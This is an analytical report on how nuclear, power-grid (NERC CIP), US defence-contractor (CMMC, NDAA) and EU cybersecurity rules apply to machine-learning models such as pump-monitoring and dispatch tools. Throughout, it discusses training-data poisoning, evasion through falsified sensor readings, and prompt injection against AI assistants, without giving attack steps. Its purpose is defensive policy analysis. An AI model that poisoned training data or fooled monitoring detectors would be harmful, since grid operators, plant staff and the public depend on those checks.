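The IAEA advises countries on nuclear security, and its guidance binds a plant only where a national regulator adopts it. Its *Computer Security Techniques at Nuclear Facilities* (2021), which the NRC drew on for the 73.110 guide, takes a graded approach. A plant assigns each function a security level according to the worst that could happen if an attacker compromised it, and the measures become stricter as the consequences grow. The IAEA's example has five levels, with level 1 the strictest.

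The agency also considers how a function would go wrong, and ranks an unnoticed change as worse than an obvious breakdown. This ranking suits machine learning well. Operators who see a blank screen because the pump model has crashed will send someone to check the bearing, but they have no reason to do so if an attacker has poisoned the model and the screen shows no problem.

The current edition of IEC 62645, published in 2019, turns a similar idea into requirements for a plant's instrumentation, control and electrical systems. It has three security degrees, from S1, the strictest, to S3. According to the NRC, the standard follows the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, and its companion, IEC 63096, bases its list of controls on ISO/IEC 27002. The two nuclear standards probably share some weaknesses of the ISO/IEC standards they draw on, including the lack of a test for evasion. But IEC 62645 ties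 the degree of protection to the system's importance to the plant, so an owner has less freedom to accept a risk than under ISO/IEC 27001 alone.

A graded approach would make the advisory version of the model easier to deal with. Under 10 CFR 73.54, the model either is a critical digital asset (CDA) or is not, and the plant has a strong incentive to argue that it is not. Under the IAEA's approach or IEC 62645, the plant could give the model a low grade and modest protection, then raise the grade if engineers came to depend on it. The plant would also have to grade the computers that train the model, as it would when drawing up zones under IEC 62443.

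## When do power-grid cybersecurity rules apply to AI?

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the bulk electric system (BES), roughly North America's high-voltage lines and larger power stations. Whether they apply to a machine-learning model depends mainly on how quickly its loss or misuse could harm the grid. They apply to a model that sends commands to generators because it could cause harm within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand could not cause harm that quickly, but some requirements may still apply if it has access to a protected system, holds sensitive information about one or monitors one for intruders.

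### From the grid to a single device

CIP-002, the standard that sets the scope, starts with the equipment that generates or carries electricity. Most transmission lines and transformers belong to the BES if they operate at 100 kilovolts or more. A power station connected at that voltage belongs if one of its generators exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or the whole plant exceeds 75 MVA, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. (For a generator, one MVA is close to one megawatt.) Most solar, wind and battery plants fall under a separate rule with only the 75 MVA threshold. Local distribution networks are generally excluded. CIP-002 also exempts equipment that the NRC regulates under a nuclear plant's cybersecurity plan, so a device does not have to meet both sets of rules.

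Owners sometimes get this first step wrong. In audits during the 2026 fiscal year, FERC staff found solar, wind or battery plants that were selling power above the threshold although nobody had assessed their computers under CIP-002. One owner had operated for more than a year before registering with NERC. Several owners were building in phases and had planned to wait until the last phase was finished. Any AI model helping to run one of these plants would also have gone unassessed.

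The utility next identifies its BES Cyber Assets, which NERC's glossary defines as devices whose loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. The 15 minutes start when the device fails to do its job or does it wrongly, even if an attacker tampered with it long before. If someone poisons a model in March and it first gives a harmful command in October, the 15 minutes start in October. The definition of a device includes the software and data on it, so it covers a model's weights once they are installed.

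A utility may not consider spare equipment when deciding whether the rules cover a device. If a generator would shut down without a pump, the pump's controller counts even when a second pump is standing by. The test is stricter in this respect than 10 CFR 73.110, the newer nuclear regulation, under which another safeguard can take a device out of scope.

Finally, the utility groups its BES Cyber Assets into BES Cyber Systems. A model's server, its database and the operator's screen might form one system. Utilities have some freedom in how they group assets. Each system then gets an impact rating, which determines most of the utility's duties for that system.

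### High, medium and low impact

The three ratings date from FERC's order *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), which also extended the rules to more systems. Under the first versions, utilities used their own methods to decide which assets were critical, and the standards didn't require them to protect the rest. Since version 5 took effect, every BES Cyber System has had at least a low rating.

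| Rating | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation | The medium-impact duties, with stricter versions of some |
| Medium | Control centres for at least 1,500 MW of generation; systems shared by 1,500 MW of generators at one plant; 500 kV substations | Background checks and training, approval and removal of access, a secured network perimeter, security updates, logging, recovery plans, protection of sensitive information |
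| Low | All other BES Cyber Systems | Security awareness, basic limits on physical and network access, an incident plan, checks on portable devices, controls on suppliers' remote access |

Several of the medium-impact duties apply only to systems that can communicate with outside networks. For low-impact systems, almost all the duties come from one standard, CIP-003. Utilities have to identify the sites that contain these systems, such as a substation or a small power station, but do not have to list each system. An auditor could therefore find no record of an AI model running at a low-impact site.

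*The Lighthouse*, a guide from ReliabilityFirst (one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC), explains that the high and medium ratings are for control centres, large substations, large generators and other critical equipment, and that everything else in the BES is rated low. Most of the grid's operational technology is now either low-impact or outside the BES, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). The share with medium or high protection is smaller than ten years ago and still shrinking, partly because many small solar, wind and battery plants are replacing a few large power stations.

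Some of these newer plants, known as "Category 2" plants, have to register with NERC but don't come under the CIP standards. They have a capacity of at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kV or more, but are too small for the BES. If one AI model controlled ten solar plants of 70 MVA each, together they could produce about as much as a large conventional generator. But each plant would be below the 75 MVA threshold, so the model would probably be outside the CIP standards entirely.

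### Three AI tools under the 15-minute test

The table shows how CIP-002 would probably apply to three AI tools. These are judgements, and a utility would need to examine its own equipment.

| Tool | Could it harm the grid within 15 minutes? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead load forecast | No, operators have hours to correct it | Outside |
| Pump model, alarm version | Yes, if a fault develops quickly or operators act at once on a false alarm | Low, or medium if one system serves at least 1,500 MW |
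| Model that dispatches generation | Yes | Low, medium or high, depending on how much generation it controls |

A grid operator uses a day-ahead forecasting model to decide which power stations should be ready the next day. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists more accurate forecasts as a benefit of machine learning. Suppose an attacker makes the model predict a peak of 38,000 MW when the true peak will be 41,000 MW. Too few stations will be ready, but operators will probably see demand running ahead of the forecast the next morning. They can then start reserve generators or buy power from neighbouring grids. The harm comes many hours after the wrong forecast, so the model is not a BES Cyber Asset.

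The reasoning behind the time limit is that people can usually correct a slow problem before it causes a blackout. A fixed limit also gives auditors something definite to check, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not. But the limit is based on how quickly harm occurs, regardless of its size. A poisoned forecast might be accurate all year and wrong only on the hottest day, when reserves are low and some power stations need 12 hours to start. That error could do far more damage than a missed alarm on one pump, yet the rules might cover only the alarm.

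Whether the rules apply also depends on how far ahead the software forecasts. If the operator uses the same software to predict demand five minutes ahead and feeds the prediction into dispatch, an error could disturb the grid almost immediately, so the software would probably be in scope.

**Pump alarm.** Bearings usually wear out over days or weeks, so if the model misses a fault, the harm will usually come too slowly to count. However, a bearing that loses its oil supply might seize in six minutes and shut down the generator. An attacker could also send a false alarm that persuades an operator to stop a healthy pump. Because the alarm is meant to get a prompt response, it would be safer to treat the model as a BES Cyber Asset, even though the company could argue that the operator makes the decision to stop the pump.

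Its rating then depends on the layout of the plant. A gas-fired station might have three 600 MW generators, each with its own cooling pump. If each pump's model runs on a separate server, an intruder in one server can affect 600 MW, and the model is low-impact. If one server runs all three models, the intruder can affect 1,800 MW, above the 1,500 MW limit, so the server is medium-impact. Keeping the models on separate servers therefore saves the company a good deal of compliance work and limits the damage from one break-in.

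A **generation dispatch** model sends power stations orders for how much to produce, often every few minutes. A false order could unbalance the grid within the time limit, so the rules clearly apply to the model. It would be high-impact at a control centre that balances 12,000 MW, but normally low-impact at one that operates 300 MW of generation.

The calculation becomes harder when several companies share a model. Suppose a contractor uses one dispatch model to run 400 MW for each of five owners. Each owner might rate its own system low, even though the contractor controls 2,000 MW from one place. In 2026, FERC's auditors found two arrangements like this, in which a parent company or a contractor controlled enough generation for a medium rating but none of the owners had taken the total into account. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes that FERC did not attribute these errors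 to AI, but a model that can manage many plants at once would make such arrangements more attractive.

The rules may still apply to an AI model when a human operator decides whether to send its recommendations to the generators. ERCOT describes decision-support tools that would help operators respond faster at critical moments. An operator who accepts a false recommendation from such a tool within two minutes can cause the same harm as an automatic order.

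The test works poorly for computers used only to train a model. If an attacker poisons the dispatch model's training data, the grid is unaffected until engineers install the new weights, perhaps weeks later. A separate training computer is therefore not a BES Cyber Asset, even if its model will run in a high-impact control centre. The utility has to follow its change procedures when it installs the weights, but by then the attacker has already poisoned the data.

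### NERC's roadmap and FERC's March 2026 approvals

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It discussed the possible benefits and risks for control rooms but did not change the scope test.

The January 2026 roadmap was a broader review of whether the CIP standards still provide enough protection. As part of it, NERC asked the industry in July 2025 to rank 34 security risks, including an attack on AI tools through poisoned training data. In NERC's example, the poisoned data causes an automatic voltage system to switch transformer settings back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power. The live system would probably be a BES Cyber Asset because it can cause harm within minutes, but the computers that held the training data might not be.

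None of the roadmap's recommendations mentions AI. NERC gives priority to basic protections, such as requiring multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems. It also proposes studying whether to extend basic controls, including an accurate inventory, to more systems. An inventory would also help with AI, because a utility needs to know which models it has in order to protect them.

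Starting with the basics is reasonable, because an intruder who can log in to a solar plant with a stolen password doesn't need to poison an AI model. But NERC's scoring method may understate the risk of new kinds of attack. One of its measures of likelihood is historical precedent, on which a risk with no known incidents gets the lowest score. Poisoning of grid models has so few documented cases that it would score low on this measure until an attack caused harm.

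FERC strengthened the low-impact rules two months later. *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), published on 24 March, approved new duties to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. They are meant to stop an attacker from combining many small break-ins into a large one. The duties would make it harder to reach an AI model at a small power station, but they do not cover the model's training or accuracy. According to NERC's roadmap, the new version suggests but does not require a second proof of identity.

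In the same month, FERC approved CIP standards revised for virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual ones. The older definitions assume that each computer is a physical device, which doesn't match how many companies run AI software. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, drafted in 2024, combines the virtualisation changes with changes to how utilities categorise control centres. None of this alters the basic 15-minute test. The changes also take time to reach utilities, and FERC's 2026 audits still used the older CIP-002-5.1a.

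### Tools that come in through access, location or purpose

The day-ahead forecast fails the 15-minute test, but the rules can still apply to it, depending on where the utility installs it. High- and medium-impact systems that use ordinary network protocols must sit inside an "electronic security perimeter", a network boundary with controlled entry points. Any other device connected inside that perimeter becomes a "protected cyber asset" and takes the highest impact rating of any system there. If engineers put the forecast server inside the same perimeter as a high-impact dispatch system to get data more easily, it must meet many of the same requirements, because an intruder could use the server to attack the other systems inside.

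A tool outside the perimeter may still have access to systems inside it. For example, a utility might let a language-model assistant read alarms from a control system and open maintenance requests. CIP-004-7, the standard on staff and access, requires the utility to approve electronic access to the control system according to need, check the approvals regularly and remove access when someone leaves. The utility has to work out how these duties apply to an assistant that uses an employee's account or its own.

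A tool can also come into scope because of the information it handles. NERC's rules protect "BES Cyber System Information", meaning non-public information that could help someone break into a BES Cyber System, such as a network diagram or a collection of network addresses. If an engineer pastes a substation's network diagram into a chatbot, the utility may have disclosed protected information even though the chatbot has no connection to the grid. The pump model's temperature readings would not normally count, because they do not help anyone break in. A model trained on network diagrams is harder to classify, because its weights may retain some of what the diagrams show.

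Many CIP requirements apply to a separate category of security tools, those that control or monitor electronic access to high- or medium-impact systems, even though their failure would not disturb the grid directly. An AI tool that searches login records for signs of an intruder probably belongs in this category. If an attacker can make it ignore certain logins, the other protections become much less useful.

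Utilities will probably use more of these tools because they will have to monitor their internal networks more closely. FERC approved a standard on this, CIP-015-1, in June 2025 and told NERC to extend it to access control systems outside the perimeter, according to a presentation by MRO (2026), another of the regional bodies. FERC approved the extended version on 10 August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. The standard requires utilities to have a way of detecting unusual network activity but lets them choose the method, so machine learning is an obvious option.

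The standard does not set a detection rate or require a test against an attacker who tries to evade the detector. NERC warns that monitoring tools can produce many ambiguous alerts if the utility does not know which devices and traffic belong on its network. A model trained while an intruder was already on the network might classify the intruder's traffic as normal.

### What FERC's auditors found in October 2026

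On 13 October 2026, FERC staff published the lessons from that year's CIP audits. One of the three lessons concerned AI tools, which the report calls "super intelligence" tools, in line with the September executive order. Auditors found these tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. Utilities generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled access.

The examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are general-purpose assistants whose main risks are leaked information and prompt injection. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how utilities secure specialised models such as the pump alarm or the dispatch tool. Staff also audited only several utilities, and the audits are not public, so it is hard to know how widespread the differences are.

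Staff linked the issue to three requirements of CIP-004-7. Requirement R4 covers approving and reviewing access to BES Cyber Systems, R5 covers removing it, and R6 covers access to protected information. Staff recommended that utilities consider how AI tools provide such access, and added considerations under the standards on network perimeters (CIP-005), system security (CIP-007), information protection (CIP-011) and suppliers (CIP-013).

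The report creates no new standard, and its recommendations are voluntary where they go beyond existing requirements. Staff reports in this series also do not bind the commission, as FERC (2025) stated in the previous year's edition. But CIP-004-7 is mandatory, so a utility may be in violation if an AI assistant gives an unapproved employee a protected network diagram.

CIP-004-7 was written for people, so some inconsistency in applying it to AI assistants is unsurprising. An employee applies for access, passes a background check and completes training, and when the employee leaves, the utility has 24 hours to remove remote access. An AI assistant doesn't go through any of these steps. For example, an engineer with permission to see network diagrams might connect an assistant to the folder that contains them. If a colleague without permission then asks the assistant about the network, the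 answer may draw on the diagrams, but the utility's records would still show only one authorised person.

A utility could deal with this by limiting the assistant to documents that the person asking may already see. It could also give the assistant its own account, make a named employee responsible for it, and review its permissions as it does those of employees. These measures would make access easier to trace, but an attacker could still use prompt injection to misuse the access the assistant legitimately has.

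Approval can also go out of date. Ampyx Cyber argues that a new feature or permission may require the utility to repeat the CIP-002 assessment as well as the access review. A forecasting assistant that can only read data may be outside the definition of a BES Cyber Asset. If it is later allowed to send its forecast straight to the dispatch system, it may be able to harm the grid within 15 minutes. This is the consultancy's interpretation, not a finding by FERC staff, but it follows fairly directly from the definition. However, a utility may not think of a new permission as a change to the grid's equipment.

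### New York's inventory of AI tools

State regulators can ask utilities about AI that the CIP standards do not cover. In September 2026, New York's regulators warned that utilities' increasing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). They ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by 16 November and explain how they govern it (Ampyx Cyber, *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*).

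The order has no 15-minute test or voltage threshold, so it covers the day-ahead forecast, an AI tool on a local distribution network and a chatbot in the billing department if one of the 12 utilities uses them. A reporting duty would show regulators which of these tools the federal rules leave out, but it does not make any of them more secure.

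## When do defence-contractor cybersecurity rules apply to AI?

US cybersecurity rules for defence contractors apply to an AI-enabled component if it handles sensitive government information, or if it protects or shares a network with systems that do. The component's purpose hardly matters, so a chatbot that rewrites one paragraph of a technical specification can be fully in scope, while a model that keeps a missile-parts factory running may be outside it. In December 2025 Congress ordered the defence department to write security requirements for AI itself, based on the existing certification programme, CMMC, but the department suspended much of that programme about seven months later.

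### From contract clause to certification

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) sets the department's rules for buying goods and services. Its clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect sensitive information they receive or create under a contract. The clause takes its security measures from NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements on matters such as access, logging and encryption. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same terms on to their subcontractors, as NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* explains.

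Contractors have had to follow SP 800-171 since 2017, but for most of that time the department accepted their claims of compliance without checking them. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. CMMC is the department's attempt to verify compliance. A second clause, 252.204-7021, makes a CMMC status a condition of winning the contract.

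The level depends mainly on the type of information, and the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) distinguishes two types. Federal contract information (FCI) is non-public information that the government provides, or a contractor generates, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which includes many weapon drawings, is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.

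| Level | Applies to | Requirements | Check as first planned | Check the department may now require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI only | 15 basic measures | Yearly self-assessment | The same |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Self-assessment or outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical programmes | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Outside assessor, then a government team | None |

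Contracts may cite these rules under two sets of numbers. In February 2026 the department abolished one related clause, 252.204-7019, and renumbered another, but left 7012 and 7021 unchanged, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record by the compliance-software company Secureframe.

### Which machines and models are in scope

A contractor finds out what an assessment covers by tracing CUI through every computer and outside service that handles it. The contractor then sorts its equipment into the five categories in the programme's regulation, 32 CFR Part 170. The AI examples in the table are judgements.

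| Category | What belongs in it | What Level 2 demands | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | Anything that stores, processes or transmits CUI | All 110 requirements | Language model that summarises marked drawings |
| Security protection asset | Anything that protects the CUI assets | The relevant requirements | Model that searches login records for intruders |
| Contractor risk managed asset | Equipment that could handle CUI, though company policy keeps CUI off it | The company's own measures, with a limited check | Sales-forecasting tool on the office network |
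| Specialised asset | Equipment that could handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as factory machines and test equipment | Documentation and management under the company's own policies | Model built into a milling machine's controller |
| Out-of-scope asset | Equipment that cannot handle CUI and is separate from systems that do | Nothing | Model on an isolated network |

This method covers computers used only to train a model, which the power-grid rules do not. If the training data includes controlled unclassified information (CUI), such a computer is a CUI asset from the start. The definition of CUI does not make clear whether the resulting model weights are also CUI, but a careful contractor would treat them as CUI because they may retain some of the data.

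All of this depends on knowing which information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), and often nobody knows. Contractors told the department that its offices mark documents inconsistently, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Larger contractors respond by demanding CMMC Level 2 from suppliers that may never see CUI.

### An engineer pastes a specification into a chatbot

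If an engineer at a company that makes submarine valves pastes a page marked CUI into a public chatbot to simplify the wording, the chatbot's servers process CUI. Clause 7012 allows this only if the cloud provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a baseline the US government uses for its own cloud services. The provider must also accept the clause's terms on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving investigators access. An ordinary consumer account almost certainly meets neither condition. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) confirms that the cloud duties survived the suspension.

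The company probably also has an incident to report. Under the clause, even an unintentional disclosure to unauthorised people is a compromise, and the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company discovers it. Deleting the conversation does not undo the disclosure, because the provider may have kept a copy.

The engineer would not have violated the rule by using the same model through a cloud service that met the conditions and that the company had approved for CUI, even though the model might have identical weights and be just as vulnerable to prompt injection. The rule governs where the information goes. A company that wants its engineers to obey it should probably give them an approved service, since a ban alone is easy to ignore.

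A separate law, section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, restricts AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain countries. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, reads the act as barring contractors from using such AI in their work on defence contracts. The engineer could therefore break that rule without pasting any CUI.

### A monitoring model in the contractor's factory

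The valve company also runs the alarm version of the example model on its milling machines, where it watches for failing spindle bearings.

Each milling machine receives a cutting program that engineers wrote from a CUI drawing, so the machine handles CUI. It is a specialised asset because it is factory equipment that the company cannot easily patch or encrypt. According to Secureframe, the company must document and manage the machine, and an assessor spot-checks it instead of testing it against all 110 requirements.

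The model runs on a separate server, whose category depends on the data it receives. If the server receives only sensor readings, and the company separates it properly from systems with CUI, it is probably out of scope. But a heavy cut makes even a healthy spindle vibrate, so engineers could reduce false alarms by also giving the model the cutting program. The server would then be a CUI asset and would have to meet all 110 requirements, which could make compliance a good deal more expensive.

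The readings alone might be sensitive, since process data can reveal what a contractor is making. The government office that runs the contract decides whether they count as CUI.

None of these categories reflects how much the factory depends on the model. An attacker who falsifies the vibration readings until a spindle breaks can stop valve production for weeks without stealing any information. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, complained in September 2026 that "nowhere in CMMC was there even mention" of how to make a manufacturing line resilient, DefenseScoop reports. That is slightly exaggerated, because the programme does mention factory equipment, though it mostly requires documentation about it.

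### How the score works

Each requirement in SP 800-171 is worth 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on how much damage a gap could do. (The exception is the written security plan, which has no points because there is no score without one.) A contractor starts at 110 and subtracts the value of everything it has not done:

score = 110 − total value of unmet requirements

The values add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. Suppose the valve company has made the model's server a CUI asset and finds four gaps.

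| Requirement | The company's gap | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication (3.5.3) | Staff log in with only a password | 5 |
| Vulnerability scanning (3.11.2) | Nobody scans the servers for known flaws | 5 |
| Control of CUI flow (3.1.3) | Nothing stops staff from sending CUI to outside services | 1 |
| Analysis of changes (3.4.4) | Engineers install retrained weights without considering the effect on security | 1 |

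The valve company loses 12 points and scores 98. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional Level 2 status and has 180 days to close the remaining gaps. But the regulation lets contractors postpone only 1-point requirements, with an exception for some encryption gaps, so the company must fix its two 5-point gaps before it can get this status. That raises its score to 108 and leaves two gaps to close during the 180 days.

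A contractor loses one point for each of the two gaps most closely connected to AI. It loses no points for using a model that an attacker can easily fool, because none of the 110 requirements covers that weakness.

Contractors enter their own scores in a government database and affirm each year that they still comply. If a contractor knowingly lies, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses plus penalties. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle such allegations. Secureframe reports that government assessors had scored the company at −170, meaning it had lost 280 of the 313 points it could lose. MORSE Corp agreed to a larger settlement of $4.6 million. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that liability comes from the false statement, whether or not anyone breaks in.

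The valve company would be taking this risk if its managers affirmed compliance while knowing that engineers regularly pasted CUI into chatbots. Running a model that attackers can fool would not by itself create the risk, because the affirmation does not cover whether a model can be fooled.

### What the July 2026 suspension changed

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relies mostly on self-assessment. Phase II would have made outside assessments standard for contracts with CUI from 10 November 2026. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and full coverage in November 2028.

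On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II and put all later dates on hold. It told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains. Clause 7012 still binds contractors, self-assessments continue, and the government still inspects selected companies, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* shows that the DFARS text still requires clause 7021, from 10 November 2028, in every contract that puts FCI or CUI on a contractor's systems.

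Large contractors can also set their own terms for suppliers. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that handle CUI for proof of certification by 30 July, and the July memo does not require it to drop that request.

The suspension may not be lawful. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, accept that the department could probably delay a phase, but argue that it cannot use a memo to remove requirements that already apply under regulations. A Florida assessment firm made a similar complaint in a December 2026 lawsuit (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

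A task force reviewing the programme set out options in October. They include clearer marking of CUI, a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 and a narrower restart of Phase II, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. The department had not approved any of them by the end of the month.

### A perfect score and a weak model

Suppose the valve company also sells the navy a model that monitors pumps on ships. The company scores 110 on its SP 800-171 assessment. It encrypts the model's weights, logs all access to them and requires staff to use two-factor authentication. Navy engineers then discover that small changes to the vibration readings can make the model miss a failing bearing. The company has still met every SP 800-171 requirement, because the requirements only cover how it protects government information on its own systems.

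The training data may be even less protected. If the company trained the model on readings from its own test pumps, those readings may not be CUI, and the company could keep them on an out-of-scope server. An intruder could poison the readings there, and the company would then move a model trained on them onto its secure network.

The department has other ways to check what it buys. A contract can specify a detection rate and an acceptance test, and officials normally have to authorise a system before it runs on the department's networks. A navy buyer who knows about evasion can ask for a test with falsified readings, but a CMMC certificate is not evidence that anyone asked for one.

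### What Congress ordered in sections 1512 and 1513

Two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with this problem more directly. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) concerns the department's own conduct and gives the department 180 days to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of AI used in national defence. The policy must address model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply chain attacks and serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when software loads the file. The policy must also include testing standards to keep systems resilient against "unauthorized manipulation", which seems broad enough to cover evasion by falsified readings, although the list doesn't mention it.

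*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, then amend the DFARS or take similar action to make contractors follow it. The listed risks include poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insiders. Congress defined the covered technology broadly to include the model's weights and source code, the data and methods used to develop it, and the software used to evaluate it. The requirements cover any company with a defence contract to develop, deploy, store or host such AI, which could include cloud providers.

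The navy's pump model would clearly be in scope, along with its training data, whether or not any of that data is CUI. This would cover the server that is otherwise out of scope. The milling-machine model and the engineer's chatbot would stay outside, because the valve company uses them for its own work and the department never acquires them. Neither section mentions drift.

As far as feasible, the framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series, to which NIST is adding control overlays for AI, and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Security has to be proportional to the risk. For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified and military command networks. The department also has to weigh the benefits against the harm of slowing AI development.

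The policy was due by 16 June 2026, and a report to Congress on the department's existing practices by 31 August. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements, only for a status update, also due on 16 June. All three deadlines have passed. The contract rules still lagged in September, when a revision to the relevant part of the DFARS changed provisions on Chinese companies, drones and personal data but left the CMMC section unchanged, according to Hive Systems.

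Section 1533 may matter more for whether a model can be fooled. It creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### Should AI rules build on CMMC?

Freshfields reads the act as an endorsement of CMMC as the natural platform for AI security. The practical case for this is good. CMMC's requirements already reach small suppliers through subcontracts, and its access controls and encryption protect a weights file as well as they protect a drawing. Contractors also have a poor record of assessing themselves, which favours a programme with outside checks. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposes loosening the standard now (Arrington,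 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*).

Objections about cost led to the suspension. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs a small company about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. McLaughlin and Rishikof point out that the company must spend the $388,600 either way, mostly on security measures that earlier rules already required. The suspension therefore saves it about $205,000. AI requirements would add to the $388,600, and a cheaper assessment would do little to reduce that added cost.

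The department also says there are too few assessors (Department of War, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). McLaughlin and Rishikof reply that assessors issued 1,666 Level 2 certificates between November 2025 and June 2026 and had the capacity for about 2,939. But outside assessments were largely optional in those months, so the spare capacity is not surprising. Even at 400 assessments a month, a rate they consider conservative, it would take about 20 years to assess the 100,000 companies that the department says need an outside assessment. Few assessors are likely to know how to test a machine-learning model.

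The stronger objection is that CMMC fits AI poorly. Its scope depends on where protected government information is held, but a model can do serious harm without holding any. A Level 2 assessment happens every three years, while a contractor may retrain a model every month. Davies wants to move away from such "point-in-time assessments" even for ordinary systems. CMMC also took from the authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 until autumn 2025 to reach its final form. It would make sense to use CMMC to protect weights and training data from theft, which it already suits, and to address manipulation through tests written into each contract.

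Britain's scheme for defence suppliers aims to protect somewhat more. The Ministry of Defence assesses the cyber risk of each contract and assigns it a level from 0 to 3, and Defence Standard 05-138 sets the controls for each level. The current edition covers a supplier's ability to withstand and recover from an attack as well as the protection of the ministry's information, so the valve company's milling machines would be harder to ignore. Since 2025 suppliers have also been able to get a Defence Cyber Certification, which an independent body awards to the organisation rather than for a single contract. The controls are general, however, so a British supplier could probably also hold a certificate while selling a monitoring model that is easy to fool.

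## What does European law add?

An EU electricity company may come under four laws because of a single monitoring model. The laws regulate the company, certain grid processes, the product's supplier and the AI's developer. The AI Act, which covers developers, explicitly requires protection against poisoning and evasion, while none of the American rules now in force for plants, grids or contractors does so. But this requirement does not start until December 2027, applies only to AI that the Act classes as "high-risk", and probably does not cover the alarm version of the pump model.

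| Law | Who must comply | What brings the pump model in | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | The electricity company | The company uses it in its operations | National laws were due by October 2024 |
| Network code on cybersecurity | Companies that matter to electricity flows between countries | It supports a process that could disturb those flows | Since June 2024, with controls phased in |
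| Cyber Resilience Act | The supplier | Someone sells it as a digital product, or inside one | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Mainly the AI system's developer | It is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity | 2 December 2027 |

### The company and the grid

NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes it into national law and the details differ between countries. It requires medium-sized and large companies that generate, transmit, distribute or supply electricity to manage the risks to all the networks and information systems they use in their operations or services. The American grid rules are much narrower because they depend on whether a device could cause harm within 15 minutes. NIS2 also covers the day-ahead forecast, the computers that train the pump model and the chatbot in the billing department.

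The required measures include risk analysis, access control, backups, secure development and checks on suppliers. A company must give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Under the directive, as under ISO/IEC 27001, the company must work out for itself how to secure a machine-learning model, and the directive contains no test for evasion attacks. But the company cannot leave its control room out of scope, and a regulator can reject its risk assessment and fine the company.

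The network code applies to fewer companies. National authorities score each company on how badly a cyberattack on it could disturb cross-border electricity flows. Companies above a lower threshold are "high-impact" and must apply minimum controls to the relevant processes. Those above a higher threshold are "critical-impact" and must apply advanced controls. The code would probably not cover a pump model at a small gas-fired station, but it could cover the same kind of model on a transformer that links two countries' grids. It could also cover a day-ahead forecast, because it has no 15-minute limit.

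### The product

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The supplier must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, protect its data and settings from tampering, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. CENELEC drafted its amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 for this law, so the pump model would get protection similar to that standard's, with good checks on the weights file but weak checks for readings that are false but plausible.

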